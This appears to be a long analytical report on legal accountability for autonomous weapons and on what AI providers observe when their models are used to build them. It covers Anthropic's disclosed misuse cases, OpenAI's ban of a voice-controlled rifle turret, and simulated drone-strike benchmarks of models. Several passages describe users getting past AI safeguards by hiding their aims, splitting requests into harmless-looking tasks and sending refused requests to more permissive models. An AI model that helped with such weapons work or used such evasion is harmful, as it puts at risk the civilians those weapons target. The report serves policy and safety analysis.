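Holding a person criminally liable requires proof of their state of mind. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires both intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have read that phrase to mean virtual certainty, so knowing of a risk is not enough.

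A commander might send a self-targeting drone to an area where it kills a family in a van. If he knew the only vehicles there were civilian, the software is no defence, and he is in the same position as a gunner who shelled the road. If he had good reason to believe the area held only military trucks, he made a mistake and probably committed no crime.

The difficult commander is the one who knew that the software was sometimes wrong. Suppose, with an invented figure, that it picks a civilian vehicle in 2% of attacks. For one launch, the chance is far below virtual certainty. Over 200 launches, the chance of at least one such error is

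1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

He can therefore be almost sure that his campaign will wrongly kill civilians without being sure that any single attack will. Prosecutors usually have to prove that a particular attack was a crime, and his lawyers would argue that the risk in that attack was only 2%.

The commander's conduct was reckless, and whether recklessness is a crime depends on the court. Human Rights Watch's *Libya*, on a drone strike that killed eight civilians at a factory, quotes the view that failing to verify who was there "would show recklessness and bad intelligence". That would usually not be enough for a conviction at the International Criminal Court (ICC) under Article 30 of the Rome Statute. The Yugoslav tribunal accepted recklessness for unlawful attacks on civilians, so the same commander might be convicted under its approach and acquitted at the ICC. The Rome Statute does let judges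 convict a military commander who should have known about his forces' crimes, but only if someone under his command committed one, and a drone cannot commit a crime.

A programmer is further from the attack than the person who ordered it, and she may have finished her work before the war began. If she wrote the software to attack ambulances, she shares the guilt of whoever launched the weapon. If the software mistook an ambulance for an army truck because she trained it on poor images, she was careless, and the Rome Statute does not punish carelessness.

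A supplier may have broken export law without being guilty of a war crime, since the Rome Statute generally requires a person who provides the means for a crime to do so for the purpose of facilitating it. National courts can be stricter. In 2005, Dutch judges convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's Iraq large quantities of a chemical that he knew would be used to make mustard gas. A prosecutor would need equally strong proof to convict a seller of edge modules.

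### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have argued that there may be nobody to blame for what an autonomous weapon does. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines whose behaviour changes as they learn, so that their makers and users cannot fully predict it. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. He argued that a programmer cannot fairly be held responsible for choices she could not foresee, nor a commander for choices he did not control, and that punishing a machine is meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths.

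The military lawyer Michael Schmitt and others reply that whoever activates the weapon remains responsible, because launching it is a human act. The commander chose the area, the time and the weapon, and should not have launched it if he could not predict what it would do there. The argument is strongest against the idea that a machine's unpredictability excuses its user, because releasing something one cannot control is a familiar kind of fault.

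It is less convincing as a prediction about trials. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander whose system "kills unforeseeably in an unobserved window" is unlikely to face prosecution. If the commander could not have foreseen the deaths, it is not obvious that he deserves punishment. But the phrase also covers a commander who could have foreseen them and did not look, and he would escape prosecution under the same intent requirement. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also objects that the UN experts' latest text puts no responsibility on the technology companies.

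The reply also has to say what the commander was required to do at launch. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes an ICRC position that suggests an operator must complete this check before launching. Sari argues that nobody can, because the duty concerns the actual person or object attacked, which is not identified until the weapon finds it. On this view, the duty continues after activation and the machine does part of the checking. The commander is still responsible for relying on the machine, but a court would have to judge whether that reliance was reasonable by examining test results and earlier errors as well as the order to launch.

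Attacks can go unprosecuted even when people control the weapon. In October 2015 an American gunship crew attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military admitted it, blamed human error and equipment failures, and disciplined 16 people, but brought no criminal charges because it judged the attack unintentional. Autonomous weapons would make such outcomes more common by removing the crew whose mistakes an inquiry could examine, but the law already tolerates careless killing. States could narrow this gap in accountability by making recklessness a war crime under the Rome Statute, though they would then have to accept the same standard for their own pilots.

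### Malfunction, human error or someone else's act

A government accused of an autonomous strike can blame a malfunction, which denies intent, or an operator's error, which also denies that the software chose the target. Or it can say that somebody else launched the weapon. The debris may be consistent with all three explanations. Edwards and colleagues write that Russian attack drones have "either drifted into or been deliberately routed" into NATO airspace from the east. Ukrainian drones have crossed into it too, so even the launcher can be in doubt.

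Governments also change their accounts. On 8 January 2020, Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian officials first blamed a technical fault. Three days later, after video of a missile strike had circulated and foreign governments had cited intelligence that pointed to one, Iran admitted that its forces had shot down the plane and called it human error.

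An accuser needs different evidence to rebut each explanation a government might give. Several drones making the same apparent mistake would weaken a claim of malfunction, and orders or a crew's mission log could contradict a claim of human error. If the government blames somebody else, the best rebuttal is evidence that a rare weapon flew from a known base. A software malfunction is especially easy to allege because outsiders cannot test the claim without the program that was running that day, and the accused government usually holds the only copy. The main exception is a weapon whose developers used an outside company's AI model, since that company may have kept its own record of their requests.

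## What AI companies can see when their models are used for weapons work

When a programmer writes a weapon's software with a commercial AI model, each request goes to the model provider's computers. The provider may receive the code, error messages, test results and the programmer's explanation of what the program is for. Arms inspectors almost never see such material. A provider can read the code before the weapon is built, while Ukrainian officials could read the code of drones at Zaporizhzhia only after recovering them.

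Providers see most when a customer uses a coding agent, a version of the model that works directly in the customer's files and runs programs there. Anthropic, which sells a coding agent called Claude Code, could tell that a group of drone developers had moved beyond simulation because they loaded their software onto circuit boards during sessions with the model. The company also holds data about each account, such as when the customer opened it. Automated filters called classifiers scan the traffic and flag or block suspicious requests, and investigators can then read an account's history as a whole.

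These records mostly help with two of the four facts an accuser needs. They can show what function the programmers wanted the software to have and, in the programmers' own words, what they knew and intended. They are much weaker evidence of presence, because a program can be written but never flown. They are also weak evidence of origin, because customers can give false names and reasons.

### Six cases from one company

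In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic described six cases of conventional weapons work that it had shut down since December 2025. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of them, users designed or wrote software for weapons. In the other two, a Chinese user collected information about foreign weapons, and the Moscow procurement manager passed off an order as biomedical research.

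Software that an AI has written does not necessarily contain AI. If Claude writes a conventional autopilot, the result is ordinary code, and using it does not make a rocket an AI weapon. Of the six cases, only the Russian drone project clearly aimed to build a weapon whose AI would choose targets. Anthropic says that the Yemeni rocket would home in on its target in the last phase of flight, but not whether it would use a trained recognition model to do so. Even with the complete record of that project, an accuser might be unable to show that the rocket was an AI weapon.

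### A rocket test in Yemen

The users in northern Yemen worked on three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. They ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research, and a third reviewing the first one's work. Anthropic says they used Claude Code "in place of human software engineers" to develop the software that steers and stabilises a flying vehicle.

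The group also test-fired a rocket. Anthropic inferred that the test went badly because the users came back within hours to work out why it had failed. This is good evidence, since engineers have little reason to ask for help with an invented failure. But nobody has published a video, a radar track or evidence of wreckage, and Anthropic writes only that the test "appears to have failed". The rocket might have exploded on its launcher or landed a few hundred metres from its target, and these outcomes would suggest different things about how close the group was to a working weapon. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. For the two missile programmes, it reports software work and goals but no test, so the 2,000 km figure is only a goal.

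The users' identity is less certain than their work. Anthropic called them a cell based in northern Yemen but did not explain how it had located them. Shalev (2026), in *Houthis Used AI To Build Weapons. CEO*, noted that the company never used the word "Houthi". El Deeb (2026), in the Associated Press story *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI*, pointed out that the Houthis control the area. They would very likely know if anyone test-fired a guided rocket there, but the engineers may have been contractors, or may have worked for one commander without the leadership knowing which tools they used.

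Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, told El Deeb it was "unreasonable and illogical" that the movement would rely on open sources to develop its military capabilities. He said its forces had modern production capabilities and technology of their own. They may well have both, but that would not contradict Anthropic's account. Anthropic says the people in all four weapons-software cases already had expertise and access to hardware, and used Claude to build and refine the software. Al-Assad did not address whether any engineer in Houthi territory had used Claude this way.

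### A drone swarm by freelancers

The Russian developers of a project called "DronDoc" or "Serafim" wanted a swarm of small attack drones that would coordinate, recognise targets and steer themselves in to strike. A small language model on board would determine whether a drone attacked, observed or returned to base. According to Anthropic, the onboard model's target classes included "person", and it could select targets and order a detonation without a human in the loop.

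So the provider had both the target list and the attack instructions that investigators look for in a wrecked drone. It could also see that the developers had trained their recognition software on combat footage from Ukraine and sorted targets into "enemy" and "friendly", with Russian systems listed as friendly. The developers repeatedly used the same point in Ukraine's Donetsk region to demonstrate a strike. A computer vision student might train software on war footage, but would not need a list of friendly Russian equipment or a strike point in Donetsk.

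The project was less advanced than some readers may have thought. Anthropic reports tests in simulation and code running on real boards, but no flight. Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026) refers to the "discovery of Russian drones designed to select human targets", but the company had discovered software for such drones. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026), an otherwise careful summary, makes a smaller change by saying the developers trained their software on "captured" footage. Anthropic wrote "scraped", which normally means copied from websites. Captured footage would suggest that the Russian army was supplying the team, whereas anyone could have scraped it.

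Anthropic judged the developers to be a small freelance team that did both civilian and military work, not a Russian state entity. It linked nine accounts to them, eight of which had done only ordinary freelance work. It also judged that the team had ties to a regional university with a research centre associated with the Russian Academy of Sciences. The developers claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence, the National Technology Initiative and the Advanced Research Foundation, a state body that The Insider compares to the American defence research agency DARPA. Anthropic could not verify these funding claims.

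Freelancers looking for clients have a reason to exaggerate their connections, so the claims on their own are weak evidence of state backing. The eight ordinary accounts are consistent with a team that had taken on one military job, but a military customer could also have hired freelancers to distance itself from the work. The provider's records cannot show which explanation is right, because any payment would have gone through banks and contracts that Claude never handled. As the contra case showed, even proof of payment would not by itself make a later attack legally attributable to Russia.

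The team opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began the project in mid-May. The company's report covers activity it disrupted up to August, so it must have caught the project within about three and a half months. By then the developers had code for most parts of the system.

### Three cases in China

Anthropic could say a good deal about what its Chinese users were making, but named none of them.

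| Case | What the company observed | What it inferred about the people | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torpedo defence (GTG-17001) | A user drafted a specification for software that aims and times an anti-torpedo weapon, and a proposal of more than 200 pages | The user had links to a Chinese defence manufacturer that hoped to sell to the navy | Which manufacturer, and which person |
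| Radar jamming (GTG-17002) | A user built about 16 software modules that rank an enemy's radars and missile sites and plan how to suppress them | The user was a defence researcher linked to institutions that included the army's Academy of Military Sciences | Whether the army had ordered the software or used it |
| Microwave weapons (GTG-17003) | A user researched foreign weapons and their suppliers from public sources and drafted briefings for senior officials | The methods were those of a state intelligence service | Who employed the user |

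The torpedo case shows how a provider can catch a false identity. The user claimed to be an equipment manufacturer in the US defence sector, but had Claude write a specification in Chinese to win the approval of a Chinese defence manufacturer. An outsider would have seen only the claim or the specification. The user also had Claude criticise each draft of the proposal as a hostile expert reviewer, so the provider could see the arguments for the weapon improve.

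In the jamming case, the user changed the software's default scenario midway through the project to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, air bases and air-defence missile batteries. This suggests that the user had a war over Taiwan in mind, but it is not evidence of a plan to attack, because armies simulate many wars they never fight. Anthropic drew its conclusion about the user's employer from account data and material its filters had flagged, which are better evidence than the user's own statements, but it published neither.

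None of the three users was clearly building an undeclared AI weapon. The jamming suite is a decision-support tool, the microwave researcher produced reports, and the torpedo specification describes a system that might contain a trained model.

### Why the requests looked ordinary

A small aircraft needs the same code to find its position and stay level whether it carries a crop camera or a warhead. This is also true of software that lets several drones share a map or plans a route around an obstacle. Even a perfect filter will therefore often have no reason to block a programmer's request for help with such code if it judges each request separately.

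The users made this harder by hiding what the software was for and by splitting their work across many sessions. Anthropic gives no success rate for its filters in the weapons cases, but it describes a similar pattern in a hacking case. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user building spying tools, but its safeguards were less consistent when he divided the work into smaller tasks that looked harmless.

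Investigators who read the sessions together can see combinations that make no sense in a civilian project. A delivery company might want both navigation code and a program that recognises people, but it would not sort those people into friends and enemies. Users also eventually have to describe their real problem to get useful help. The Yemeni group, for example, concealed its goals from Claude but then had to ask why its rocket had failed.

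Reading an account's whole history works less well when the work is divided among people. In its chapter on biology, Anthropic notes that the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A freelancer who writes one module for a drone may likewise not know that it is for a weapon, in which case his account would contain no sign of one. Investigators would first have to connect him to his colleagues.

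### The gun turret that everyone could see

In January 2025, a video that spread on social media made it plain that an OpenAI model was being used to control a weapon. It showed a motorised rifle mount that obeyed spoken commands, built by an engineer who calls himself STS 3D. When he said, "ChatGPT, we're under attack from the front left and front right," the rifle swung round and fired what appeared to be blanks at the nearby walls. He had connected the mount to OpenAI's Realtime API, which lets a program hold a spoken conversation with the company's model.

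OpenAI cut off the engineer's access. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*, the company told Tangermann that it had "proactively identified" the violation and told the engineer to stop before the journalist asked about it. OpenAI's rules forbid customers from using its services to develop or use weapons, or to automate certain systems that can affect people's safety.

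"Proactively" may mean only that OpenAI acted before a journalist called. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* reported that the company had viewed the video, and OpenAI's quoted statement does not show that its own monitoring had caught the account before the video spread. The case is good evidence that a provider will act when a customer publicizes his weapon, but little evidence that OpenAI could have found a customer who kept quiet. Anthropic observes, in discussing biology, that openly malicious users are often not very sophisticated.

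The ban was also unusually effective, because the turret sent each spoken command to OpenAI's computers and could not interpret commands without them. The drone team, by contrast, was using Claude to write code, which would keep running without Claude. Even the turret's maker could start again, since, as Gizmodo pointed out, plenty of open-source models could do the same job. He could run one on his own machine, where no company could switch it off.

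### What a ban leaves behind

Anthropic says that it blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests, but not all. It does not give numbers, so readers cannot tell what share its filters stopped. The users were still able to ask Claude about the failed rocket test, so the ban came after the test. A provider may not act promptly even if it can see a weapon's development early.

By that time the group had built simulation tools that worked offline and needed neither Claude nor commercial engineering software such as MATLAB. The Russian developers had Claude save code directly into their own project files, so a ban would not remove it. The Chinese user who wrote the jamming suite had connected it to another AI model running on an internal network. In all three cases the company could refuse further help but could not take back what it had already provided.

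A ban still sets such a group back. If Claude was doing the work of several software engineers, the Yemeni cell lost that help all at once and had to finish its guidance software with people it may not have had or a model that may have been worse. The delay would be greatest for groups that depended most on the model and had saved the least work. Anthropic does not estimate how long any of the six would need to recover.

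Anthropic's biology cases suggest that banned users can recover quickly. In May 2026 the company banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in blocked countries access to its models. The operator was back within days, and he changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Basu took this as a reminder of how little one laboratory's safety rules can achieve alone. In its weapons cases, Anthropic says it shared its findings with other AI companies when it found the same people using their products. This helps only if those companies look for weapons work and are willing to ban paying customers for it.

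The provider may also have no record to read. Some business services promise not to retain what customers send, and one of the biology researchers' routes to Claude ran through such a service. An open-weight model on a private machine sends nothing to a provider. Anthropic found that the Chinese open-weight models it tested were behind the best commercial ones but still had a worrying ability to identify targets and improve weapons. The six cases therefore cover only use that a provider can see, by people who chose a hosted American model even though they were in countries where the company does not offer it.

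### How far to trust the company's account

Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, wrote that security experts had largely applauded the company's findings, but noted the lack of broader figures on the scale of misuse. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, which are not typical. The six cases could be nearly everything its investigators found or a small sample. To judge how well the method works, outsiders would need to know how many accounts the investigators examined for weapons work, how many they cleared, how many they banned and how often they reversed a ban.

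Even the count of six weapons cases depends on how the company sorted its cases. It put an Iran-linked user who compiled handbooks for targeting American warships under a different heading, although a navy might consider that case at least as serious as a 200-page torpedo proposal. All six weapons cases come from China, Russia and Yemen. It is unclear from the published cases whether this is because weapons developers in Europe and the United States did not use Claude in forbidden ways or because investigators paid them less attention.

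Outsiders also have no way to check the details. The company published technical traces from its hacking cases that other firms can look for on their own networks, which Martin counted in its favour. Weapons code leaves no such traces, and publishing the code or the conversations would help the next group to build a weapon. Reporters could photograph a module from the Zaporizhzhia drones and ask Nvidia what it was, but nobody outside the company and those it briefed can check a chat history in a similar way. A government or a neutral laboratory could read the records in confidence and publish a judgement, which would strengthen the evidence without releasing the code.

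Anthropic has several interests in the story. It sells Claude, and the claim that Claude can replace a team of engineers, even on a rocket project, helps to advertise it. Anthropic also argues that its tests show the need for safety measures on the provider's own platform, which supports its practice of selling access to its models rather than releasing their parameters. Two days after the company published its cases, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities, as Shalev reported, and frightening examples strengthen that argument. By November the company had a share prospectus. *Anthropic's prospectus* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, argued that the document revealed the limits of AI safeguards and human oversight.

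Some of what the company disclosed runs against those interests. Admitting that its filters let requests through and that a cell went on to fire a rocket does little to reassure investors, so those admissions are the most believable parts of its account. Its claims about how quickly it acted and how completely it shut down each operation need more support because they make it look good. The company uses "disrupted" to mean that it banned every account it could link to the people involved, and it cannot know about the accounts it failed to link.

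David Agranovich, who founded Meta's team for disrupting such threats and now works at Google, worried about the opposite danger. He predicted that some coverage would report the misuse of Claude without mentioning that the public knew of it only because Anthropic had investigated. "If we don't incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they'll stop," he wrote, in a post that Martin quoted. Google would be subject to any such requirement, so his openness to one carries some weight. Voluntary disclosure also lets each company decide what counts as a weapons case.

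That decision is partly commercial. By the time OpenAI cut off the turret's maker, it had removed a ban on military use from its policies and agreed to work with Anduril, a maker of AI-powered drones and missiles, on systems to defend against drone attacks. It is sensible to treat a defence contractor that answers to a government differently from a private individual with a rifle. But this means a provider looks for weapons work that breaks its own rules, while an arms inspector would want a broader search.

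### The cost to ordinary developers

After these investigations, Anthropic introduced new classifiers to detect and block work on weapons and high-yield explosives. Far more people build delivery drones, farm robots and model rockets than build weapons, so even an accurate filter will mostly catch the wrong ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 customers use a model for drones and robots and that 20 of them are making weapons. A filter flags 90% of the weapons makers and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else:

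20 × 0.9 = 18 weapons makers,

99,980 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 others.

Fewer than 2% of the flagged customers would be making weapons. Blocking them all automatically would stop about 55 legitimate developers for each weapons maker. If investigators read the histories first, they could clear most of the 1,000 legitimate developers, but they would have to read the private work of all 1,000, and the 18 weapons makers would continue in the meantime.

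The Russian case is the closest to a documented example of account bans harming innocent users, because eight of the team's nine accounts had done only ordinary freelance work. The company's practice is to ban every linked account, so the team would have lost all nine. The example is weak, though, because the team was building an autonomous weapon and had got round the company's geographic restrictions. A subcontractor in a permitted country would have a better complaint if he lost his account because a client had used his vehicle-recognition code in a drone.

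He could appeal and explain what he thought the code was for. The company would then have to decide whether to believe him, much like the distributor who reads a buyer's end-use statement, except that it could compare his explanation with everything he had typed.

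## Simulated tests of AI models as weapons programmers

A customer's account shows what he asked a model to build but not whether the code would have worked. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes an attempt to test such code in a simulator. The company's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, had five models write flight software for a small quadcopter and measured how well it flew.

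Each model received a written brief and a drone with a camera, in a simulation with wind and imperfect sensors. Working without human help, it wrote a program, launched the drone and received the data an engineer would collect after a test flight: the result, the flight path, the sensor log and camera pictures. It could then change the program and fly again, up to 12 times in most tests. Conditions varied between launches so that a model could not memorise one scenario, but every model faced the same set of conditions.

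Models are better at writing such programs than at flying drones directly. The testing firm Andon Labs found that when a model gave a drone one movement command at a time, the drone was too slow to follow anybody and the model steered it badly. A finished program reacts much faster and runs without the model that wrote it.

### The scores

In the main test, the drone started in the air, a few hundred metres from a vehicle that the testers had marked in the first camera image. The program had to track that vehicle and strike it, so the test covered terminal guidance but not target selection. Nine settings varied how the vehicle moved, how visible it was and what stood around it. Each model had five attempts of 12 launches in each setting, for 60 launches per setting and 540 in all.

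In a second test, the drone had to find a target roughly ahead of it and drop weights on it. A flight counted as a success if the median miss was at most five metres.

| | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes: parked, easily seen vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Strikes: vehicle at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Strikes: all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
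| Drops: stationary, marked target | nearly all | 92% | nearly all | 83% | 92% |
| Drops: moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | under half |
| Drops: weaving target in gusty wind | 28% | 4% | 7% | almost none | almost none |

Kimi K3 is a Chinese open-weight model, and the other four are Anthropic's own. When the vehicle was a dull colour, only Opus 5 hit it, on 8% of launches. No model could reliably hit the vehicle when it was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys.

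The third test was to fly a drone to a destination while its GPS signal was lost or false, as often happens in Ukraine. With a clean signal, every model except Sonnet 5 usually stopped within a metre or two of the destination. When the signal dropped out on the final approach, Opus 5 typically ended 15 to 20 metres away, the two Mythos models a little under 30, and Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 well over 100. All of them did poorly against a false signal that drifted slowly, and none succeeded in the hardest setting.

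The 20% average for Opus 5 depends heavily on Anthropic's choice of settings. About 48 of its roughly 108 hits came against the parked vehicle, and a test with more parked vehicles and fewer decoys would have produced a much higher figure. The ranking is also less certain than it looks. Mythos Preview hit the parked vehicle about ten more times than Mythos 5 did, but launches within an attempt all depend on the same evolving program, so each model had only five independent tries, and one bad start could account for much of the difference.

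The strike rates also combine how quickly a model corrected its program with how accurate the final version was, because they include the early launches. A model that missed twice and then hit ten times in a row would score 83%. Opus 5's 80% could therefore come from a program that soon almost never missed, or from one that missed a fifth of the time throughout. Somebody building a weapon would use only the final version, and its accuracy can't be determined from the average.

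### Expertise as a warning sign

Arms inspectors have long watched for specialists as well as materials. A group that wants precise weapons has traditionally needed people who can write guidance software, and somebody may notice if it recruits them or sends students abroad to learn. In these tests, the best model worked from a written brief, with no engineer involved, and programmed a simulated drone that usually hit a parked vehicle. If an intelligence agency finds no guidance engineers in an organisation, that is now weaker evidence that the organisation has no guided weapons.

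How much less depends on how rare the skill was, and for small drones it may not have been very rare. In *DroneBench*, Holder tested Claude models on four drone-control problems in early 2026. Most of the problems took Holder, an aerospace engineer, an hour or two. He thinks the field is not that hard and that a motivated attacker could have managed in 2022. His speed is weak evidence of what an untrained person could do, but Kallenborn noted that hobbyists had built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

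The absence of a specialist was always a more useful clue for missiles than for quadcopters, because missiles are much harder to guide. Anthropic's tests used only a quadcopter, so they show a model replacing expertise mostly where that clue was least useful. The cell in Yemen that used Claude for rocket software is better evidence about missiles, but its members already had expertise. The tests still weaken Gubrud and Altmann's hope that the need for large-scale testing would expose autonomous weapons. Builders who have put a program through a dozen simulated flights may need fewer outdoor flights, which somebody could film. They would need some outdoor tests, as well as parts and a workshop, which Anthropic expects to remain an important constraint for now.

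A builder who relies on a model may also understand less about the resulting program. An engineer who wrote the tracking code herself could tell a court which vehicles it was likely to confuse, but someone who accepted the code because it hit the target in a simulator might honestly not know. That would make it even harder to prove what the people behind a weapon knew.

### The open-weight gap

Kimi K3's scores matter more than Opus 5's for undeclared weapons because Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, and no provider can monitor people who run it privately.

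How far Kimi K3 trailed depended on the task. In the strike test it was barely better than Sonnet 5, the weakest of the Claude models, and almost all its hits were against the parked vehicle. It did just as badly against GPS interference. But it put 53% of its drops close to a moving target, while Sonnet 5 missed most of the time, and it was not far behind the best model on a stationary target. A better model would help little with dropping something on a parked truck, but a great deal with hitting a moving truck under jamming.

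Anthropic warns that the gap between open-weight and commercial models "should not be mistaken for safety" and will eventually close. That forecast is reasonable, but the weapons results can't show a trend because they include only one open-weight model at one moment. Open-weight models could also become dangerous while the gap remains. If next year's best one merely matches Opus 5 as it was in September 2026, a private user will be able to get software that usually hits a parked vehicle in a simulator, however far ahead commercial models are by then.

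Other work on open models has mostly tested them as pilots or spotters. The experiments in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) included three models that ran on a laptop and flew simulated aircraft by choosing from ready-made commands such as "take off". In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, small open models navigated well but were poor at following the required procedure and at stopping when they should. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) found that newer models, among them Kimi K3.1 Pro, usually agreed to mark targets in drone images, but did not establish how effective the models would be in a real weapon.

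### From the simulator to a real drone

Anthropic acknowledges that for anything meant to work on a battlefield, "nothing substitutes for testing in hardware". Its simulated images were much simpler than real ones, which could make the scores too high or too low. A program that works on a clean, empty road may fail in glare or dust. But it is easier to make a vehicle blend into a simulated background than a real one, and many real drones have better cameras than the simulated one did.

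The closest check on this is a test of surveillance. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* reports results from Drone-Bench, a benchmark in which models program a drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. (It is unrelated to Holder's similarly named test.) Andon Labs built the benchmark in consultation with Anthropic, but didn't give Anthropic access to it, and ran it on 15 models from three developers. The models were tested on five simulated tasks that together made up the job, and the best model then had to do the whole job on a real drone.

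That model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In the simulator, it did well at recognising and following the person but badly at building a map of the office. The real flight showed the same strength and weakness. The drone followed its target more closely than it did with the testers' own software, but it also flew into a wall that the program had wrongly identified as a doorway. However, this was a slow flight in a single office with few people, which is much easier to simulate than a windy road.

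Other programs written by AI have worked on real machines. In *Robot builds a robot's brain*, Burke (2025) had a model write all the code for a drone's control station and demonstrated it on a real drone in flight. *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a two-armed laboratory robot that ran programs developed with the successor to Opus 5, without the model's involvement during the trials. Because a robot on a bench does not have to stay in the air, this result is only modest evidence that AI-written programs could guide a drone to a target.

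### What people can do with and without the models

Anthropic did not report how human engineers would do on the weapons tasks, so it is unclear whether an 80% strike rate is what a professional could achieve in an afternoon or better than most professionals would manage with 12 launches. Anthropic also did not measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without one.

Drone-Bench compares models with a human baseline set by people at Andon Labs, who were AI experts and not full-time roboticists. They wrote their solutions with the help of coding agents, and a model passes a task by doing at least as well as they did. This is a realistic standard for a small group today, but it doesn't show what the same people could have done without the agents.

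The nearest experiment on uplift, meaning how much AI helps human programmers, is Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), which randomly divided eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams that had to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with Claude took about half as long and was the only one to make substantial progress towards a dog that fetched the ball unaided. With only one team on each side, a single talented member could explain much of the difference. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, found that Claude Opus 4.7 working alone was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at the tasks the participants had completed, so the question is now partly what AI can do without human programmers.

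When a model can do a job by itself, its solo score roughly measures what it offers a complete beginner, who needs only to pass on the brief and run the result. By that reasoning, the lack of an uplift study matters less for assessing amateurs than for assessing states. Solo scores are a poor measure of how much an army's own engineers would gain, and those engineers are better placed to turn a program into a working weapon.

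### Whether the scores are a floor

Anthropic calls the scores "a floor rather than a ceiling". Its models had no internet access, no library of complete solutions and nobody to study the flight data with them. A determined person would have more help, and could also run a model many times and keep the best program. Repeated runs could make a large difference, judging by Drone-Bench. Fable 5 reached the human baseline on four of its five tasks in at least one of ten runs, but on only three on average. Across the models, typical performance lagged best performance by about six months.

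The claim is convincing for software tested in simulation but much less so for weapons. Anthropic gave its models a working simulator that reported every miss accurately. A real group would have to build its own, as the Yemeni cell did, or use real flights instead. The real aircraft could then do worse than the simulated one for reasons the test did not include, so the 80% is not a lower bound on what a real drone would achieve.

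Anthropic also designed the tests and ran them on its own models, so its commercial interests matter here, as they did in its misuse report. Independent tests give some support to its general findings. Holder found that the pass rate of Claude models on his four problems rose from 20% to 60% in three months. He also thought the models were weaker at drone control than at ordinary programming, probably because most drone code is restricted by defence companies, while website code is public. If he is right, secrecy rules written for human engineers have also held back the models.

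### Newer models

The models in the September tests were soon out of date. Eleven days after Anthropic published its scores, Bloj (2026) reported in *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had become the first model to pass Drone-Bench. A first pass does not mean that it would succeed every time, because typical runs lag behind the best ones. The next day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) describes gains in coding over Opus 5, and the executive summary covers biological, chemical and cyber risks but mentions no test of conventional weapons.

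Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that the two models made substantial progress on robotics evaluations. The independent evaluator METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, where one can check whether an answer works. METR was assessing skill at AI research, but a task in a flight simulator that reports each miss is also verifiable.

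Progress in robot control in general has also sped up. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) puts the improvement at more than ninefold in the three months to November, against 2.4-fold in the year before. Playground ranks robot models and invites developers to submit theirs, so it gains from interest in the rankings. Its index does not measure drones or weapons. The September scores probably understate what the leading models can now do, but none of these results shows by how much.

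## Licensing, and monitoring of model access and computing power

Export controls act on the parts of a weapon, but governments could also regulate the AI. They could license the companies that build capable models or the people who use them, require model providers to check their customers, or monitor the large computers that developers use to train models. Advocates of these measures mostly worry about cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that escape human control, rather than small drones, so any effect on undeclared AI weapons would be a by-product.

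### Licences for developers and users

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing that a new federal agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. Nothing came of the proposal at the time. By early December 2026 several bills of this kind were before Congress, but none had become law.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise tests of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to licensing, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before any deployment, including within the company. The FRONTIER Act would set no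 binding federal safety standards and, like the MONITOR Act, would rely on independent organisations to do the checking.

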